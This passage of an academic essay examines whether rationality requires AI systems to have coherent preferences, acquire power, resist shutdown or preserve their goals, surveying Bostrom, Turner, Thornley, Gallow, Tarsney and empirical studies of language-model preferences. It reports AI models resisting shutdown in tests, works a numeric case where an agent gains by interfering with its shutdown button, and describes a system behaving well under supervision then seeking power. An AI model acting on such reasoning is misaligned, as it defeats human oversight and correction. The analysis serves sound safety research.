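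Bales reports an argument from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues that this problem also applies to as-if maximisers, even though they don't have to calculate anything. They argue that if an agent's choices always match those of a maximiser, something about the agent must have solved the same intractable problem. An AI could make the problem easier by describing the world more coarsely, though this might leave out things that matter to it, or it could approximate the solution. Computational limits are therefore a reason to doubt that AI systems will maximise exactly in complicated situations, but systems could still come close in many of them.

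The most interesting drawback Bales identifies affects an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying to make things worse. The original AI may therefore have a reason not to build a coherent successor, provided it cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about. Omohundro's self-improving system would face a similar choice, since it would have to judge any change by the preferences it already had.

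Coherence may even be harder for more capable systems. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, and so has more preferences to keep consistent. The number of pairs to compare rises from three with three outcomes to 499,500 with 1,000 outcomes.

Bales accepts a weaker form of avoidance, on which exploitability will push AGI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. The researcher Katja Grace had reached a similar position in 2021, in a reply to Shah. She agreed that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI must be goal-directed, but thought they suggested some pressure in that direction, at least for systems that already have something like goals. The three positions are compatible. We can't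 tell from the arguments how strong the pressure is, so we have to look at actual systems.

### What language models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

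To analyse the answers, the researchers assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict answers that the researchers left out of the calculation, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

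Larger models did better on almost every measure. If a model chose between outcomes at random, its preferences would be cyclic in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their utilities for lotteries came closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. This held even when a model had to judge the probabilities, as when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories for particular candidates. GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages or placed them within long software-engineering logs.

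Nobody set out to give these models a utility function, so this is some evidence for the kind of pressure that Bales and Grace describe. It is weaker evidence about completeness. Some models answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as expressing indifference, and the utilities fit better as a result. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no view. Telling indifference from a preferential gap would take a further test, like adding a dollar in the Fabergé egg example. The models are also old by now; the most capable ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

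*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model has a single ranking with noise around it. It compares models' choices with the patterns that such noise could produce, and finds inconsistencies that remain after controlling for the order of the options, their labels and differences between prompts. One test is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time choose A over C at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b violated this condition in choices about who should survive a car accident.

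A violation of this condition needn't involve a cycle, and can also occur if some utilities are much noisier than others. But if the paper is right that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, the model is more like Bales's board than like any one member. Each ranking might be coherent even though the resulting choices are not.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for a kayak and $200 for a tent, it should also estimate that she would need to be paid $100 to swap the kayak for the tent. The models' answers didn't fit this pattern, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This shows that a model can be inconsistent about amounts, which a test of simple choices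 between two outcomes might miss. It doesn't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, because the judgements were about somebody else's preferences.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model that states coherent preferences may not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many choices that the utilities don't predict. Naming a painting is also only a statement, so the test doesn't show whether a model would act on its preferences.

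They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the utilities reflect something inside the model and aren't just a convenient summary of its answers. But information can be present in a model without guiding its behaviour.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test. They measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting various policies. On average, a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. A panel of other language models compared the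 pieces in pairs without knowing which outcome was at stake.

If the rankings worked as incentives, the models should have written better when they could win something they ranked highly. They didn't, although other changes to the instructions did affect their work:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
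| Urging the model to do well, against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when urged to, so they were clearly capable of better work. Offering a larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, they wrote no better than with no prize.

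The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case the result is little evidence of whether they would act on their preferences when it mattered. But the harmful outcomes did make their work worse, so they weren't simply ignoring the prize. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, which may explain the difference. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Stated preferences may therefore predict what a model will recommend or refuse better than how hard it will work for something. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, which could behave differently.

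### Longer tasks and erratic mistakes

Researchers can also look for coherence in how systems fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into squared bias and variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. The paper calls the share of error from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

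High bias looks like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, while high variance looks more like unpredictable failure, as in an industrial accident. The paper found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several. In one artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

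This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from Mazeika and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. For example, someone can have perfectly transitive preferences about holidays and still miss her flights for a different reason each time. A model can also become more incoherent in this sense while its total error falls. If its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its total error falls from 20 to 4, but the share due to variance rises from 20% to 75%.

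The result still matters for predictions about AI. If capable systems' failures on long tasks are mostly erratic, modelling those systems as efficient maximisers of the wrong utility function will often lead to wrong predictions about how they fail. The result is less reassuring about what they do when they succeed.

### Designs that break an axiom on purpose

Developers may also have some choice about how coherent to make their systems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as a standard for designing or analysing AI. They argue that rational agents don't need to satisfy it, and that satisfying it isn't enough for rationality, since the theory doesn't explain how reasons should shape preferences. They suggest building tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. A translation system, for instance, could consistently prefer accurate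 translations to inaccurate ones without ranking a good translation against a cure for malaria. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected.

Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. For example, an AI might collect coins until someone turns it off. It prefers two coins to one when its shutdown time is the same either way, but it has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at six, however many coins each brings. None of its preferences would therefore lead it to pay to delay its shutdown.

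Indifference wouldn't have the same effect as a preferential gap, which can remain when an extra coin is added to one option. Suppose the AI had complete and transitive preferences and was indifferent between one coin by noon and one coin by six. It would then have to prefer two coins by six to one coin by noon, so an extra coin could give it a reason to keep running.

The philosopher Mitchell Barrington proposes absolute constraints, which forbid an AI from performing certain acts however much good they would do. Such an AI might refuse to replace humanity with a larger population of happier beings, even if its other values favoured doing so. The simplest model ranks every option that involves a forbidden act below every option that doesn't, which violates continuity. Barrington argues that these systems wouldn't maximise expected value but wouldn't behave irrationally either. This is consistent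 with the lack of a true money pump for continuity.

It is harder to say how such an AI should handle risk. Almost any act might have a tiny chance of leading to a forbidden result, so banning every act with such a chance could stop the AI from doing anything. If the constraint instead allows any act with less than a 5% chance of that result, it permits ten acts that each carry an independent 1% chance, even though together they carry a chance of almost 10%.

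Yudkowsky warns in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that anyone who builds an incoherent system for safety must contend with the optimisation that produces it and any optimisation it applies to itself. Thornley and Barrington can reply that their designs don't lead to sure losses, so optimisation has none to remove. But training rewards good performance in general. If an AI scores higher whenever it runs for longer, training may teach it to prefer longer runs, even if its incomplete preferences never led to a sure loss. Developers who wanted to keep those preferences incomplete would have to make sure that training didn't reward the AI for running longer.

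## Whether rationality requires acquiring resources and power

Even if an AI maximises expected utility, whether it would gather resources depends on what it values and what else it could do. The usual argument that it would is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He holds that, for agents with very different goals and in many situations, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes survival, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

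Thorstad separates three claims: Goal Realization (resources and power would help with many goals), Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue them) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity).

Goal Realization is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. Goal Pursuit doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone wants to control the world.

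Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right. Better technology could reduce the energy or time a project takes, whatever the agent wants. But how much the agent minds using that energy or time, or minds the side effects, depends on its utility function.

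### Three end states

A small model shows why keeping options open tends to be useful. An agent must choose between a door, which leads to end state A, and a corridor, which leads to a choice between end states B and C. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw a utility for each end state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows its own utilities and takes the corridor if it prefers B or C to A.

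There are six equally likely ways to rank the three states, and A comes first in two of them. The corridor leads to the other two states, so it is better for two thirds of utility functions. If it led to nine states instead of two, it would be better for nine tenths.

The model uses very little of expected-utility theory. It involves no risk, so Rhoda, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, would choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does. Anyone who ranks the three states and wants the best one will do the same. Rejecting independence therefore doesn't get rid of the result, but small changes to the model make a large difference to it:

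| Change to the model | Share of utility functions that favour the corridor |
|---|---|
| No change | 66.7% |
| The corridor costs 0.1 | 56.7% |
| The corridor costs 0.2 | 46.9% |
| The corridor has a 10% risk of an outcome worth 0 | 60% |
| The corridor has a 25% risk of an outcome worth 0 | 50% |
| A coin toss, not the agent, decides between B and C | 50% |
| A is three times as likely as B, and as C, to be the agent's favourite | 40% |
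| Half of all agents care only about whether they use the door or the corridor | 58.3% |

If taking the corridor lowers the agent's utility by c, the agent takes it only when the better of B and C beats A by more than c, and the share is 2/3 − c + c³/3. A loss of about 0.17, roughly a sixth of the distance between the worst and best possible utilities, reduces the share to one half. The coin toss also reduces it to one half, because it removes the choice that gave the corridor its advantage. The row where A is a likely favourite represents the case where developers have had some success in giving the agent the goals they intended.

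The last row covers goals about actions. If an agent cares only about how it acts, and is as likely to prefer the door as the corridor, the end states don't affect its choice. If half of all agents are like this, the share is 58.3%, the average of 50% and 66.7%.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it. The model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

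"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the reward an agent could collect from its present state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states averages 2/3.

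To say what holds for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues count the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. For an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, the reasoning applies to the door and the corridor like this:

1. Take any reward function that makes A the best place to settle.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. Now B is the best place to settle, so the agent should take the corridor.
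3. Every shuffle that favours the door therefore has a partner that favours the corridor, so the door can't win the count.
4. The shuffles that make C best are left over, so the corridor wins.

If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, two of their six possible arrangements favour the door and four favour the corridor. Similar reasoning works in much larger environments, provided that the places where an agent could settle after one action include a relabelled copy of the places where it could settle after another.

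Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which programmers often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that stays on can usually settle in many other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's scoring system.

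The theorem doesn't show that agents will accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate them at other agents' expense when the agent gives enough weight to the future. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a very large gain for a few goals can raise it even if most don't gain.

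Real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many other ways of making decisions that can be redirected towards different outcomes. If they are right, an AI could tend to seek power without maximising expected utility, so concern about power-seeking would not depend on whether rationality requires maximisation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it can choose whether to do so in a new situation.

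Thorstad objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting shuffles. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would prefer to rob her if we swapped the values he gives these outcomes, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If we also include the options of blackmailing and murdering her, he would prefer a crime under most shuffles, but including them doesn't make him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

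Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If AI systems would go, we could protect ourselves by offering it to them. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are all much alike, then it was a mistake to infer so much from counting shutdown as a single state.

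The three-state model has the same weakness. If we divide A into ten slightly different states and give each its own random utility, the corridor is better for only one sixth of utility functions. As with the fruit trader's dated apples, we need to know which differences an agent could care about before we can count outcomes.

### Staying switched on

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often do more to achieve the goal if it still exists. This argument doesn't rely on counting. Omohundro's chess robot had the same reason to stop people from unplugging it. Bostrom adds that software that can easily copy itself might have little need to preserve any particular copy.

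Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two premises missing between this argument and the conclusion that AI will dangerously resist being shut down. First, the argument needs a premise about how the agent weighs all its goals together, because surviving may help with one goal and hinder another, such as respecting what people want. Second, it needs to cover situations in which the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with those goals might do better by letting people turn it off.

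Elliott Thornley's theorem about shutdown, which Thorstad discusses, shows that whether an agent resists shutdown depends on its preferences. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Thornley proves, under several assumptions including transitivity and a weakened form of independence, that the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

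Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying on and 4 to being shut down. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected utility is 7. If interfering reduces that chance to 10%, the agent's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it should interfere.

But Thornley also assumes that the agent cares only about the effects of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If the agent counts interfering as a loss of 3, interfering is worth only 6.4 and the agent should leave the button alone. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but this doesn't show that rationality requires resisting.

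### Random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by granting Bostrom's assumptions that a superintelligent AI will have desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat those desires as random. The AI has a separate utility for each way the world could turn out, including what the AI does. We have no reason to expect a higher utility for one world than for another, and knowing how much the AI likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the rest.

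If the AI faces a single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that it is as likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is gardening. With more than two acts or more than one choice, he finds some biases:

- The AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- It is more likely to choose acts that give it more choices later.
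- In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, while another could lead to any of a hundred. We expect the same utility from both, but the good and bad worlds among the hundred tend to cancel out. The certain act's expected utility is therefore more likely to be unusually high or unusually low, and when there are several acts to choose from, the AI chooses the one with the highest. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the AI has a 38% chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, and 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two.

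The bias towards later choices is the one in the three-state model. Gallow imagines an AI that each day can either take that day's prize or wait for the next day's. It will probably wait on the first day, since the first prize would have to be better than all the later ones to be worth taking.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because an AI can't be sure what it would do afterwards. Keeping choices open also isn't the same as staying alive. Suppose an AI can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death and the same choice again if it survives. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

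This prediction is strange because it assumes that the AI might care about any detail of what happens. It seems more likely that a trained system would care about a few features of the world, such as how many customers it has served, and would regard many histories as equally good. If those features took time to bring about, survival would usually be useful. Gallow's results are therefore a good reply to someone who expects disaster because an AI's goals could be *anything*, but we can't infer much from them about an AI with more orderly goals.

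These results are not very reassuring either. Gallow proves that an AI with random desires choosing among four acts has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one, including the one that is worst for us.

### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the thesis than Gallow does. Like Gallow, he considers an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, but he attaches utilities only to final outcomes. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over those outcomes.

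An agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the first if it offers every lottery that the second offers, and some others too. If the extra lotteries would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, it will almost certainly choose the first, and will accept some small risk to get there. Extra money, energy or computing power might have this effect.

Survival fits the definition too, with some idealisation. Because a dead agent can't influence anything, a living one could get the same results by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well. Tarsney treats free information the same way, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

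But nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities and opens others. Tarsney proves that, without knowing more about an agent's goals, we can't rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts which one it is likely to choose. In the case behind his proof, an agent can either rule out one outcome or make one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the best expected utility it can get depends on how easy it is to please:

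| | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and make the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Give one outcome a chance of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that would be happy with every outcome but one wants the power to avoid that outcome, while an agent that would be happy with only one outcome wants the power to make it more likely. No single measure of which power is greater would predict both choices.

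An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Most maximisers would find that ability tempting, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. If AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and none can hope for anything close to total control, the thesis is much less useful for predicting what they will do.

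Tarsney points out that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, so it might reject an option that would give it power even if that option would help with all its other goals. But if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power needn't come at the expense of another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

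### Milk, chewing gum and 32 paperclips

Many goals don't seem to require much power. Gallow describes an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. This AI would be irrational to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is itself what promotes the goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job, and will get it if he does nothing but lose it if he follows up. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

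Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Eating people would promote almost any goal a person might have better than eating poison would. This gives us little reason to fear that person, who will rarely have to choose between the two. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but few agents will have only those options. It would be more worrying if extreme resources promoted almost any goal better than *moderate* ones, but Sharadin thinks they don't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop can buy it as easily with $1 as with $1 million.

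An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need a separate theory of promotion, since expected-utility theory already compares each option with the others. But this comparison supports Sharadin's main point. Whether the agent should acquire extreme resources depends on how much it would gain over its next best option, and for limited goals the gain may be tiny or zero.

Bostrom replies that a tiny gain in expected utility can be enough reason to seek more resources. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It could use more resources to check, and it would keep checking for ever if nothing else had a higher expected utility.

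Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure has 0. The agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and a check, with any necessary repairs, would make it 99.9% sure. The check would add 0.009 to its expected utility, and another that took it to 99.99% would add 0.0009. If checking doesn't lower the agent's utility, it should do both and keep checking. If each check lowers its utility by even 0.001, it should do the first and stop.

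A bounded goal is therefore not enough to remove the incentive, but adding a small fixed penalty for each check usually is, because the gain from each further check keeps shrinking. The milk AI faces such a penalty before it delivers the milk, since every delay counts against it. After delivery it might face none, and then it could start checking too. The penalty must also lower the agent's own expected utility. If its checks used up a town's electricity, that would give it a reason to stop only if it cared about the town or about something the people there could do in response.

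### Goals without a natural limit

The case for acquiring resources is much stronger when a goal covers a large part of the world and a long period. For example, if an AI's goal is to prevent as much disease as possible over the next thousand years, another laboratory and a power station to run it would nearly always help. Being shut down this year would prevent the AI from achieving almost everything it otherwise could.

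Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals could expand using very few of its existing resources. It could launch a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds, and this initial launch could eventually give it resources across much of the observable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans and build stronger defences around the planet. Bostrom allows that expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks this technology or faces competitors of similar power.

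In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that AGI will probably develop some broad goals that people don't want it to have, and that training could reinforce them. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen the goal. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

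In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith answers the objection that the desire for power is a product of human evolution. He argues that a system that plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective will have an incentive to seek power by default, because power is useful for pursuing objectives and not because humans seek it. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train systems not to seek power, since human evolution was never directed at that goal.

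Thorstad replies that a broad goal isn't enough by itself to make an AI dangerous. The AI would also have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care about its goal so much that it outweighed everything else. Stuart Russell imagines an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is some evidence that language models interpret goals less crudely than Russell's AI does, but it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, because models don't always act on the preferences they state.

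### What the norm requires of a particular agent

Expected-utility theory contains no rule about resources. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions make the first better and infinitely many make the second better. If an agent can care about its acts themselves, not only their consequences, then for any act there are utility functions that make that act better than all the alternatives.

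Any requirement to acquire resources therefore comes from an agent's utilities, credences and options. The advice to take an umbrella came from the same three things, and a walker who loved getting wet had no reason to follow it. Similarly, the AI that wants to prevent disease might have to acquire another laboratory if it believed this would help, but not if it believed the money would do more good elsewhere or cared enough about the people already using the building.

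If maximising expected utility is a categorical norm, this conclusion has the uncomfortable implication that an AI whose utilities favoured seizing a power station would be irrational not to seize it. The same norm would forbid an AI from seizing it if the AI cared enough about the people who relied on the power.

The two-thirds figure in the three-state model measures our ignorance about the agent and gives the agent itself no reason to act. An agent that likes A best should take the door, however many other utility functions favour the corridor.

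## Whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals

An agent seems more likely to achieve almost any goal if it still has that goal tomorrow. Its reason to keep its present goals therefore looks more general than a reason to seize a power station, which depends on what the agent wants. Omohundro's chess robot would, for this reason, resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list of convergent goals, calls goal preservation the most plausible item on it.

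The argument depends on which standard an agent could use to compare goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that is considering switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and it will probably keep the old one.

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. The chess robot should revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant, such as dropping its plan to buy a chess book after reading a bad review. Bostrom also suggests that keeping the same final goals could be a large part of what survival means for software, since programs might swap memories, skills and even personalities while pursuing the same goals.

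### Paperclips today and cakes tomorrow

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can make 10 a day and has two days left to run. At the end of the first day it can replace this goal with the goal of baking cakes, and it would then spend the second day baking. It will make 20 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches, so by its present goal it should not switch.

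This assumes that the AI judges the second day by the goal it has on the first. Let V₁ be the utility function it has on day 1, V₂ the one it has on day 2, and s₁ and s₂ what happens on those days. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The AI could judge both days by its present utility function:

Value by the present goal = E[V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂)]

Or it could judge each day by the utility function it will have on that day:

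Value by each day's goal = E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂)]

Suppose V₁ assigns 1 to each paperclip and V₂, after a switch, assigns 1 to each cake. The first formula gives 20 for keeping the goal and 10 for switching. If the AI can bake 10 cakes a day, the second formula gives 20 either way, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. If it can bake 30 a day, the second formula gives 40 for switching, so the AI should switch. It might do even better with a goal that takes no work, such as wanting the moon to exist.

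The second formula requires a common scale for the AI's earlier and later utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide one, just as it doesn't let us compare utilities between two travellers. The scale of each utility function is arbitrary, so we could represent the same liking for cakes by assigning a tenth of a unit to each cake. Thirty cakes would then be worth 3, and switching would score only 13. The first formula doesn't have this problem because it uses a single utility function.

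### Which agents would rewrite their own goals

A designer might worry that an AI able to edit its own program would give itself an easier goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, investigated when this would happen by comparing agents that evaluate the future in different ways:

- A realistic agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, and understands that changing its goal would change what it does.
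- An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A hedonistic agent judges each moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.

If the AI can bake 30 cakes a day, these agents score the switch as follows:

| | Keep making paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 20 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 20 | 20 |
| Hedonistic | 20 | 40 |

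Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to rewrite its utility function so that everything gets the highest possible score. An ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it may change its goal by accident because it sees no difference between keeping the goal and changing it. A realistic agent makes only changes that do not reduce its utility, as measured by its current utility function. For example, if its goal is to make paperclips without breaking any windows, it might drop the condition about windows when none are within reach.

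To preserve its goal, an agent must therefore foresee the effects of changing it and judge those effects by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent does both. They call it harmless in the sense that the agent will keep its original goal. Keeping that goal is desirable only if the agent's designers chose the right one.

We can't tell from these theorems which agents are rational. The ignorant agent has a false belief about its own future behaviour, so it is making some mistake. The hedonistic agent isn't obviously making any, since it correctly predicts that it will bake cakes and be pleased with them.

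### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up its goal without being instrumentally irrational at all. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Applied to the paperclip AI, their argument runs like this:

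1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On day 1 the AI has the goal of making paperclips, and makes them.
3. On day 2 it makes none, but it no longer has that goal, so means-rationality doesn't require it to make any.
4. There is therefore no time at which it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

Those who deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals also draw on the wide-scope reading of the means-end rule, on which an agent can comply by giving up the end. The narrow-scope reading wouldn't obviously help their opponents, because it requires an agent to take the means to an end only while the agent has that end.

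Ends-rationality, which concerns whether an agent's goals are themselves rational, might give an agent a reason to preserve them. Someone who thinks murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her want to commit it, whether or not she wants to keep her present goals. But Bostrom and Omohundro can't rely on reasons like hers, because they want to predict what an agent would do whatever its final goals are, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a highly intelligent agent to ignore any moral truths there may be. An agent that chose its ends for reasons might also find good reasons to change them.

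Human examples can also mislead us because changing a person's goals can affect her well-being. It seems foolish for a woman to take a drug that would stop her caring about her friends, perhaps because losing that concern may make her life worse. The superintelligence that Southan and colleagues consider may have no well-being, so changing its goals might not make it worse off.

They claim only that rationality about means permits an agent to abandon its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can rationally keep its goals for that reason. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, or assume that an AI, like the hedonistic agent, would gain satisfaction from doing so. If they are right, an AI's skill at finding means to its goals is not enough to infer that it will protect those goals.

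### Marian's button

One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows where critics disagree. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows all this and doesn't press the button.

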